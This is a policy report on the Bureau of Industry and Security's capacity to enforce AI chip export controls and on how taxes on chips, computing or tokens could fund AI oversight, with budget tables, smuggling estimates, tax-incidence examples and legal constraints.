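The US fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2022 ended a week before the first chip rules. The figures for that year come mostly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022*, and the latest ones from its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The last column uses calendar 2025 for licensing and fiscal 2025 for everything else.

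| | 2022 (before) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ($ million) | 163 | 191 | 191 |
| Licence applications processed | 40,765 | 37,943 | about 30,500 |
| Average processing time | 37 days | 38 days | 62 days |
| End-use checks | 1,151 | 1,509 | 1,840 |
| Of these, before granting a licence | 84 | 54 | 54 |
| Criminal convictions | 58 | 67 | 65 |
| Civil penalties ($ million) | 1.9 | 303.4 | 108.1 |

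BIS made 60% more end-use checks in 2025 than in 2022, but it processed fewer licence applications and took much longer to do so. The staff figures, which GAO supplies up to 2024, help to explain the difference. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the later enforcement figures to a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

| | 2013 | 2024 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
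| Budget ($ million) | 94 | 191 | 235 | 450 |
| All funded positions | 403 | 585 | not given | 1,077 |
| Licensing and rule-making positions | 217 | 218 | not given | 38 more |
| Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | not given | not given | 25 | 65 |

The 2026 budget is from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the totals requested for 2027 are from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

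### Where the money came from

GAO's figures show that BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and grew by 52% after adjusting for inflation. This contradicts a report in the trade magazine Export Compliance Manager (2025) that the budget hadn't increased in nearly a decade.

GAO found that BIS used most of the increases of 2022 and 2023 to enforce the new controls on Russia and set up an office to keep hostile governments' technology out of American networks and products, so chips were not the main reason for the increases. That office received 104 of the 182 positions BIS gained between 2013 and 2024. Emergency funding for Ukraine paid for 16 special agents, six analysts and officers in Finland and Taiwan, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023).

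The budget then stayed flat until 2025, while BIS tightened its chip rules several times. For 2026, the Trump administration requested $303 million, and a House bill would have provided the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The final budget of $235 million gave BIS about 40% of the requested increase.

Chips have since become a central argument for more BIS funding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that BIS needed more money to stop semiconductors reaching China, and that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The fines might cover the agents' cost to the Treasury, but BIS doesn't keep them and can't legally charge for licences, so its budget still depends on Congress.

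### Why licences take longer

BIS had 217 positions for licensing and rule-making in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over the decade to 2023, the applications it processed rose by 53%, or from about 114 per position to about 174. Many of these applications also became harder to judge, because an officer considering a shipment of AI chips has to think about who might rent or resell them.

The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in which its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, blamed the Trump administration for the delays and noted that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. But that figure covers the whole department, and she had to ask BIS how many of its own staff had left.

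BIS blames a 43-day government shutdown and says its average was already 60 days in 2024. If that figure is right, almost all the slowdown happened before President Trump returned to office. It is hard to check, because BIS had not given Congress its 2024 annual report when Warren wrote in July 2026.

The average may also understate how long exporters wait, since it covers only the applications that BIS has finished. If BIS processed 90 applications in 40 days each and left ten waiting for a year, the average would still be 40 days. Some companies surveyed for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) said they had been waiting one to two years. Only 30% of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other agencies involved. These companies want to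 sell to China, so they have reason to complain, but long waits aren't confined to exports to China. Licences to send chips to allies such as Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

Slower decisions could be more careful, but granting fewer licences doesn't show that officials have become better at judging applications. Kessler says BIS used to rubber-stamp applications, and the agency granted only 16 new licences for sales to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with over 2,100 under President Biden.

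### What the penalties show

Kessler told Congress that penalties rose more than 18-fold, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This overstates the improvement, because 2024 was unusually low. In fiscal 2023 BIS imposed $303 million in civil penalties alone, $300 million of it from one case against Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei. In fiscal 2025, Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. The annual total depends mostly on whether a very large case happened to end that year.

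Convictions are a steadier measure, and they have changed little since 2022. They rose before that, from 36 in 2020 to 50 in 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*.

The large cases show that BIS can enforce its rules against big technology companies. In February 2026 it reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over exports of chipmaking equipment. But neither this case nor those against Seagate and Cadence was about AI chips.

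### How many chips get through?

No government publishes a count of smuggled AI chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide largely because they worked from press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much smuggling had gone unnoticed.

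In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people familiar with the deals that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Assuming a price of $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that is about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same pace. The two estimates are broadly consistent, but both miss deals that left no public trace and were unknown to the newspaper's sources.

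Even 140,000 chips would be only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, but they would be enough for seven clusters of 20,000.

Prosecutors have started to bring cases on a similar scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the charges are true and the servers cost the same $50,000 per chip, the scheme involved about 50,000 chips, and the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range looks too low.

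These prosecutions are evidence of skill, because investigators had to follow goods and payments through several countries. They also suggest how much BIS's ordinary checks had missed. In 2022 and 2023 only one of its seven permanent overseas posts, Singapore, was in Southeast Asia. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling, better detection or both, so it isn't possible to tell from the number of cases whether BIS is catching a larger share of the smuggling.

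### Rules that keep changing

BIS has had to enforce rules that changed every few months. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and BIS tightened the limits a year later to cover them. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

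In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) calls this an "informal rescission". A draft rule of March 2026 would have allowed site visits to buyers placing large orders, but by late July BIS had not issued a replacement, according to Warren's letter.

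Policy on chip exports to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and a few months later the administration agreed to license it in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, on the same day prosecutors announced guilty pleas for smuggling it. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS began reviewing applications for chips of about that level case by case instead of presuming denial. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers.

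Case-by-case licensing should teach officials more than a ban does, because they have to examine each buyer's plans and security, but it also takes more of their time. Warren reports that in 2026 BIS instead gave G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, licence-free access to advanced chips. Without applications, BIS loses a regular source of information about who is buying the chips and why.

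In September 2025 BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to many firms they own. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. It added no companies to the list between 9 October 2025 and Warren's letter in late July 2026, and Reuters reported that officials had held off listing over 100 companies flagged as security risks. An agency can investigate a company thoroughly and still be unable to act if its political leaders give priority to a trade deal.

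Frequent changes also take up staff time. Exporters made 35,516 phone and email inquiries to BIS in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. Since August 2025, BIS has also had to give congressional committees yearly reports on end-use checks and licences for listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). These reports should make its work easier for outsiders to judge. The Chip Security Act would give BIS more duties if Congress passes it.

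### Slow growth or too much work?

On an optimistic view, licensing has built capacity slowly, as the IAEA's inspectors built theirs after Iraq. BIS regained access to China, increased its checks by 60%, and helped uncover a smuggling scheme worth billions. Its enforcement unit has grown from 171 positions in 2013 to 299. New agents need years to learn how smuggling networks operate, so the benefits of recent hiring may not be visible yet.

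The pessimistic view is that BIS's work has grown faster than the agency. Kessler, who has reason to defend BIS's record, says its enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle and resources that are "spread too thin". He wants the enforcement unit to be "orders of magnitude larger". Warren, on the other side of politics, reaches a similar conclusion about capacity. Over the same years, BIS also became responsible for new controls on Russia, some firearms exports and a growing number of tariff investigations.

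The pessimistic view explains more of the record. The number of licensing positions didn't grow even as chip controls made licensing more important. BIS last produced a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. When GAO asked how the plan had been used, the people associated with it had left the agency. BIS will struggle to turn a new duty into lasting capacity if it doesn't know how many people it needs.

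Enforcement has grown, as the optimistic view holds, but chip licensing was not the main reason. Until 2025, most of the new money was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and concern about foreign technology in American products. The 2027 budget request would be a better test of the optimistic view, because one of the request's main justifications is stopping the diversion of chips. But most of the new positions would be for investigators, not for people who can test AI models.

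### From chips to models

In September 2024 BIS tried to extend its oversight from chips to AI models. To carry out Executive Order 14110, the 2023 reporting order, it ran a trial survey and then proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would have had to report any plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large computing cluster within the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about their security, ownership of the model weights and safety test results. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

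BIS never finalised the rule after President Trump revoked the order. In fiscal 2025 the agency began surveys of ammunition and chemical suppliers instead.

The proposal partly supports the ambitious claim. When the government wanted information about AI developers, it turned to an agency that already dealt with chipmakers and knew how to protect companies' secrets. But the authority for the rule came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industries important to defence, not from the power to license chips. The skills needed to assess the answers were also in a separate institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Commerce had put model testing. The institute's small budget is another problem.

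The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by giving BIS direct legal authority over some models. It would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models that developers keep private, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The administration decided not to enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether BIS's licensing officers would have learned to assess models the way they assess hardware.

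The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September 2023, and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. The Dutch task is much easier than BIS's because the country has one main exporter, whose engineers regularly service the machines in customers' factories. Even so, the Dutch government chose its data protection authority, not its export control officials, to coordinate oversight of algorithms.

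BIS has successfully moved into a new field once. Its office for foreign technology threats now enforces a rule that will keep Chinese and Russian software out of new American cars from model year 2027, and Kessler says several carmakers have already changed their plans because of it. The office grew from 11 to 32 employees during fiscal 2023. It could grow because it had its own legal mandate and Congress paid for new positions, and BIS hired a contractor to work out what staff it would need. GAO describes the office's mission as distinct from export control, so its progress is weak evidence that licensing skills transfer. It more strongly suggests that a government wanting an AI regulator inside a chip agency would have to fund and staff it separately.

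## How could chips or computing be taxed, and at what cost?

Controlling chips has brought BIS hardly any money of its own, but a tax could raise money more directly. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options for American local, state and federal governments, from a fee on the water that data centres use to a surcharge on employers who replace workers with AI. Seven possible tax bases (things a government taxes) involve chips or computing directly. The second column of the table shows which company would legally owe the tax, although that company might pass the cost on.

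| Tax base | Who pays | Who reports | What the state would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales or imports | Chip designer or importer | The same company | How many chips enter the country, and who first buys them |
| Chip exports | Exporter | Exporter | Which foreign buyers receive chips |
| Ownership of chips | Data centre owner | Owner, every year | Who holds which chips, and where |
| Hours of use | Cloud company or its customer | Cloud company | Who uses how much computing, and when |
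| Tokens sold | AI company | AI company, with the cloud company as a check | How much people use AI models, and in which countries |
| Data-centre electricity | Data centre operator | Electricity supplier | Where the large data centres are, and how much power they draw |
| Chipmaker's economic rent | Chip designer | Chip designer | The designer's costs and profits |

A tax on chip sales or imports would be the cheapest to run, because only a few companies would pay it. But Google makes chips for its own use, which never have a sale price. A legislature could tax performance instead, much as the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals charged more for the more damaging ones. At $10 for each H100-equivalent, the tax on one of Google's TPUv7 chips would be about $23.

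An annual tax on ownership would show where chips are now, not only who first bought them. Congress might struggle to impose one. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and courts would probably treat a tax on owning property as direct. This rule doesn't apply to states and cities, but many already give data centres exemptions from ordinary sales and property taxes.

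Taxing hours of use would give a regulator the most information about AI development, because the tax returns would show how much computing each developer rented. Cloud companies generally bill by time, so they already keep these records. Renting 10,000 H100s for 60 days comes to 14.4 million chip-hours, and a tax of one cent per chip-hour would raise $144,000. Developers that own their chips would have to report from internal logs, which are harder to check.

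Electricity use is easy to measure because suppliers already meter it. According to Faivre and Cen's *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $8.8 million. Faivre and Cen point out that separating AI from other computing is much harder. They ask, for example, whether the electricity used for a web search counts as AI-related if the results later help to train a model.

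### How would anyone audit a token tax?

Many AI companies charge business customers by the token, so a tax on tokens could be based on their existing bills. Irwin and colleagues propose that the AI company owe a percentage of each bill to the country where the customer is. The cloud company that runs the model would check the figures and report them to the government.

The cloud company would first try to verify the number of tokens from its own logs, without seeing how the model produced them. An AI company could defeat this check in several ways. The same text can be split into tokens differently, so the AI company could bill customers for a high count and report a low one. It could also claim that a cheaper model had written the answer. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and an outsider can't count those tokens.

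If the check failed, the company would pay tax on a standard number of tokens for that kind of model and language. Irwin and colleagues take this idea from Norway, which taxes oil companies using official "norm" prices instead of the prices they report. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the company's systems, which would expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so for now auditors would have to look inside the company's systems every time.

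A company that ran a free, downloadable model on its own servers would buy no tokens, and the cloud companies would have nothing to report. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such companies through an international registry of advanced chips. A token tax might therefore need a chip registry to cover them.

But much of this auditing may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax office needs to know the size of the bill, not the number of tokens, and tax offices already check companies' sales. Token counts matter if the government charges a fixed sum per token. Irwin and colleagues argue against taxing operations because, if engineers halve the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations also halves, while a token tax stays the same. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but a percentage tax would fall too if the company passed the saving on to its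 customers.

Supporters of token taxes also disagree about whom to tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, not businesses. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed taxing large-scale corporate use but not consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Most economists would agree with Irwin and colleagues on this point.

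### Why taxing hardware is usually inefficient

Suppose an insurance company can process a batch of claims with $90 of computing or $100 of staff time, so it chooses computing. If the government then taxes computing at 20%, the computing costs $108, and the company uses staff instead. Processing the same claims now costs the economy $10 more, and the government collects nothing. A 20% tax on the finished insurance policy wouldn't cause this switch, because computing would still be cheaper than staff.

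Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people finally consume and not the goods that companies use in production. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this result to computing in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. A tax on chips or data centres is a tax on capital, so it discourages investment that would have made the economy more productive. They therefore consider it a secondary option while people are still the main consumers, useful mainly if something limits consumption taxes. A tax on AI tokens sold to final consumers avoids this problem, and a government could collect it through an ordinary sales or value-added tax.

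Their advice changes for a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they produce. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then miss much of the economy, so a government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best rate is

tax rate = 1 − β

where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

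Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a way to raise money. They explicitly leave out taxes meant to change behaviour or make companies pay for the harm they cause, including the existential risks of AI. They show that a hardware tax is an expensive way to fund general spending, but not whether a small one would be worth having for its effect on safety or the records it creates.

### Who would bear a tax on chips?

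A chip tax's effect on prices depends partly on how much sellers compete. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. Buyers would take 50,000 chips if the chips were free, and 1,000 fewer for each $1,000 added to the price. The government then taxes each chip $2,000.

| Market | Price before tax | Price after tax | Paid by buyers | Paid by seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
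| One seller | $30,000 | $31,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One seller that can make only 15,000 chips | $35,000 | $35,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

Competing sellers have no profit to give up, so the price rises by the whole tax. A single seller earns the most by setting its price halfway between its cost and $50,000, the price at which nobody buys. The tax raises its cost to $12,000, so the best price rises by only $1,000. In the last row, the seller can't make enough chips to satisfy demand and already charges the most that buyers will pay for them, so it has to absorb the tax.

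These results depend on how buyers respond to prices. If each 1% rise in price always reduced sales by about 1.5%, a single seller would charge three times its cost, and a $2,000 tax would raise the price by $6,000.

Nvidia is probably closest to the last row, because packaging and memory limit how many chips it can sell. That may change, since by October 2026 it had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table also assumes that the tax applies to every buyer worldwide. If only one small country imposed it, Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere at full price, so that country's buyers would pay nearly all of the tax.

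Market power also makes the tax more wasteful. In the single-seller case without a supply limit, the tax raises $38 million, but the seller loses $39 million in profit and buyers are $19.5 million worse off, for a net loss of $20.5 million. With competing sellers, the tax raises $76 million and the net loss is only $2 million. The loss is larger with a single seller because its high price already keeps chip sales too low, and the tax reduces them further.

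### Taxing the chipmaker's profits

The single seller in the example makes a $400 million profit before the tax. A 10% tax on that profit, instead of a tax on each chip, would raise $40 million. The price would stay at $30,000, because the price that maximizes the seller's total profit also maximizes the 90% it keeps.

Korinek and Lockwood argue in a footnote that if chipmakers earn economic rent, for example because they have a monopoly, taxing it is an efficient way to raise money. Their objection to taxing hardware is about taxing the normal return that investors need before they will pay for a data centre. Nvidia might keep designing chips for much less than it earns now. Tom's Hardware reports that its net income was $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October.

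Some of that income isn't rent, though. Nvidia spent years developing chips and software before it knew how large the market would be, and other companies made similar investments and lost money. If investors expect a government to tax the winners heavily and ignore the losers, they will fund fewer of these investments. Economists' usual solution is a cash-flow tax, in which the government shares a company's costs as well as its income. At a rate of 30%, a company that spends $100 million designing a chip immediately gets $30 million back, and later pays 30% of what the chip earns. If the chip earns $110 million, the company has put in $70 million and kept $77 million. That is a 10% return, the same as it would have made without the tax. If the chip fails, the government loses its $30 million. Korinek and Lockwood warn that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice.

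A regulator would also learn very little about AI from a rent tax. The tax would require accountants who can distinguish rent from a reward for risk, but they wouldn't need to know where the chips were. Only a government with authority over the chipmaker could collect it, which for Nvidia mainly means the United States.

### The case against a compute tax

The economist Brian Albrecht opposes any tax on compute. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he argues that the cost would spread to everything that uses computing, from drug discovery to fraud detection. He expects the burden to fall largely on workers through lower wages, because investors can move their capital elsewhere. He adds that computing may help people who don't pay for it, for instance when one company's experience makes chips cheaper for everybody. That would justify a subsidy, although he doubts that governments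 know how to design one.

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that governments use special taxes to discourage harmful goods such as cigarettes, and that AI isn't a harmful good. It also argues that predictions about jobs are too uncertain to justify rewriting the tax code now. It expects a compute tax to be measured in tokens and cites Korinek and Lockwood's opposition to taxing hardware, but Korinek and Lockwood oppose token taxes only when businesses buy the tokens.

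These arguments are strong against a tax large enough to slow automation or pay everybody an income, but weaker against a small charge. Albrecht notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so by his rule a 10% tax does 10,000 times as much damage as a 0.1% tax while raising at most 100 times as much revenue. But the rule understates the damage from a small tax on a company with market power. In the single-seller example above, a charge of $30 on a $30,000 chip costs the economy about 50 cents for every dollar it raises. If packaging limits the supply of chips, as in the last row of the table, the charge costs the economy nothing.

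Albrecht also doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute. He argues that a narrow definition would let companies relabel their equipment, while a broad one would cover every phone. The problem seems manageable for chips, because US export rules already identify advanced ones by their performance. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within those rules, but a company would have little reason to redesign a chip to avoid a 0.1% tax. Albrecht's objection is more convincing for a tax on hours of use, since a data centre can use the same chips for AI and other work.

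The existing tax system also favours machines. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted by Albrecht, points out that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Korinek and Lockwood note that when companies borrow to invest, deductions for interest and early depreciation can turn the tax on that investment into a subsidy. A small hardware tax would offset part of this advantage, though reducing the tax breaks would be simpler.

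The taxes economists prefer would give an AI regulator the least useful records. A value-added tax shows the value of sales, and a rent tax shows profits. Taxes on chip ownership or hours of use would reveal much more about who is developing AI, but they tax production. If the rate were very low, the records might be worth the economic cost.

A registry could collect the same records without a tax, but Faivre and Cen argue that companies already know how to file tax returns and governments know how to audit them. They also note that the US Senate can pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally from this simple-majority process, so it could probably be used to pass a small chip tax but not a registry that raised no money.

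### How much would a small tax raise?

A 0.1% tax on all of Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $356 million a year if sales continued at the pace of the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia has since reported sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October. At that pace, the tax would raise about $430 million a year.

No single government could tax the sale of every chip. Nvidia made $60.1 billion of the October figure from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other customers, but this split doesn't show where the chips ended up, because American hyperscalers also build data centres abroad. The third column of the table assumes that the United States could tax half of the sales, and the last column compares the resulting revenue with the roughly $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in fiscal 2025. The figures don't account for any fall in sales caused by the tax.

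| Tax rate | All sales | Half of sales | Half of sales, as a share of federal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $430 million | $215 million | 0.004% |
| 1% | $4.3 billion | $2.2 billion | 0.04% |
| 10% | $43 billion | $22 billion | 0.4% |

The total would be somewhat higher if the tax also covered chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. A country that accounted for only 1% of Nvidia's sales would raise $4.3 million at the lowest rate, enough to pay perhaps a few dozen officials.

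Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant difference. That is right for a national budget. Bloomberg Government reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, and even a 10% chip tax would replace only about 1% of that. But even $215 million would be a large sum for a regulator, since it is almost as much as BIS's whole budget for 2026.

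Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales equal only about 8% of US federal revenue, so even a tax that took all of that money couldn't turn the United States into a rentier state today. The result could be different for Taiwan, which has a much smaller budget and is home to TSMC.

### The payments on sales to China

The United States has tried twice to collect money from AI chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, in return for export licences. He had asked for 20%, according to Fortune (2025).

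OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025) reported that it was unclear what legal authority the deal rested on, or whether the payment counted as a tax. Bernstein analysts estimated that the deal would reduce gross margins on the chips by 5 to 15 percentage points, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*. The companies would lose the full 15 points if they couldn't raise their prices at all.

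HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15%* reported a projection of $3.45 billion from a 15% charge on Nvidia's H20 sales in China, based on the 1.5 million chips it might have sold there without an earlier ban. But Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, 15% of which is $7.5 million. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the money would help pay down the national debt, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA’s 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax*. Neither the companies nor the Treasury appears to have published a figure for actual payments.

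The second attempt has a clearer legal form. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% import duty on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips in Taiwan, so those bound for China would not normally pass through the United States. Transport Topics' *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff* explains that the new export rule requires these chips to be tested in the United States, and the government collects the duty when they arrive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional tariff imposed on imports of some semiconductors* lists chips for American data centres among the exemptions.

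An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, estimated the possible gain at 0.13% of US tax revenue, or nearly $7 billion a year. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then reported that it sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and other licensed chips of the same generation to China in the quarter to October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports.

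If the 25% duty applied to the full sale price of all those chips, it would come to $600 million. The real figure could be lower, because importers may declare a lower value at customs. It could also be higher, because around 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Importers would already have owed the duty on any that had passed through the United States, whether or not a Chinese customer had paid for them.

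Customs duties go into the Treasury's general fund, and a 1935 law sets aside an amount equal to 30% of them for farm programmes and school meals. None of the chip duty is reserved for BIS or for overseeing AI. The duty also produces records mostly about chips that leave the country, which BIS already licenses, and chips used to train American models are exempt.

### Why the United States can't simply tax exports

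The Export Clause of the US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states had insisted on it because they depended on exporting crops and feared that a northern majority would tax those exports. The ban applies however low the rate. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a charge of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo, which Congress had imposed to pay for maintaining harbours. The government argued that the charge was a user fee, but the court held that it was a tax because a ship's use of a harbour doesn't depend on the value of its cargo.

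The ruling did not bar a fee that matches the cost of a service, such as processing an export licence. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering licence applications. Congress could repeal that ban with an ordinary law, whereas taxing exports would require a constitutional amendment.

The 15% deal seems to conflict with the ban on fees, since the companies agreed to pay to get licences. It is less certain that the deal also violated the Export Clause, which protects goods exported "from any State", because a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China never enters a US state. A court may never decide the question, because the obvious plaintiffs, Nvidia and AMD, both agreed to the deal.

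The 25% duty avoids the most direct conflict because it is an import duty, not a fee that BIS charges for a licence. A challenger could still argue that it is a disguised export tax, since it falls largely on chips that are about to leave the country. Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty if they re-export the goods, but the proclamation doesn't allow this (EY, 2026).

A broader US chip tax would therefore have to fall on chips used at home and exempt those sold abroad. That would give companies a reason to claim exports that never happened, as refrigerant importers allegedly did to avoid the ozone tax. Congress would have to make sure that the tax office could see BIS's export records to check these claims.

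## Can a charge on industry pay for a competent and independent regulator?

A 0.1% tax on half of Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise more than seven times what the Trump administration has asked Congress to spend in fiscal 2027 on the federal office that tests AI models. Faivre and Cen argue that governments should use AI taxes to pay for oversight. Recent AI laws depend on an agency that can monitor companies, investigate violations and keep up with new models, but they rarely fund one. Annual budgets change with political priorities, whereas a tax on the AI sector would bring in money every year from the companies whose work creates the need for oversight. They suggest the tax could fall on an activity that indicates this need, such as the computing used to train frontier models.

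They acknowledge that a law would have to earmark the money. They also give discouraging harmful activity as a reason to tax AI, but if such a tax works, its revenue falls, as it did with the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. A tax that pays inspectors therefore has to fall on something companies will keep doing.

### What AI regulators spend now

The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million for CAISI, and that NIST requested $73 million for 2027. ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding, gives the same amounts for 2026. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) puts CAISI's share of the $73 million at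 $28 million, up from $11 million.

Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million, and has more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission launched its AI Office in 2024 with €46.5 million from existing programmes. These amounts are only roughly comparable, because the British institute also pays outside researchers and most of the AI Office's units don't work on safety.

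None of the three charges the companies it examines. The British institute is still much better funded than CAISI, which suggests that a government can pay for AI expertise out of ordinary taxes if ministers want it enough.

CAISI's funding shows how much ordinary budgets depend on what politicians want. The 2027 request would more than double it while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House version would cut the laboratories slightly further. CAISI could grow while the scientists around it lose their jobs. The request would also cut funding for tax enforcement, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026), and a chip tax would need tax inspectors.

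IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that properly funding CAISI would cost about as much as one F-35A fighter jet. It suggests a larger appropriation, money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and a foundation that could help NIST recruit. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

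### Who controls the money

A legislature can pay for a regulator in three main ways.

| | General revenue | Earmarked tax | User fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers in general | Companies that sell or use the taxed good | Companies the agency regulates |
| What sets the amount | The legislature, usually every year | The tax rate multiplied by the tax base | The agency's costs, divided among the companies |
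| Who can cut or divert it | The legislature, or a government that holds back spending | The legislature, by changing the law, taking money from the fund or cutting the agency's other income | The legislature, by capping the fee or letting it expire, or a court, if the agency set it unlawfully |

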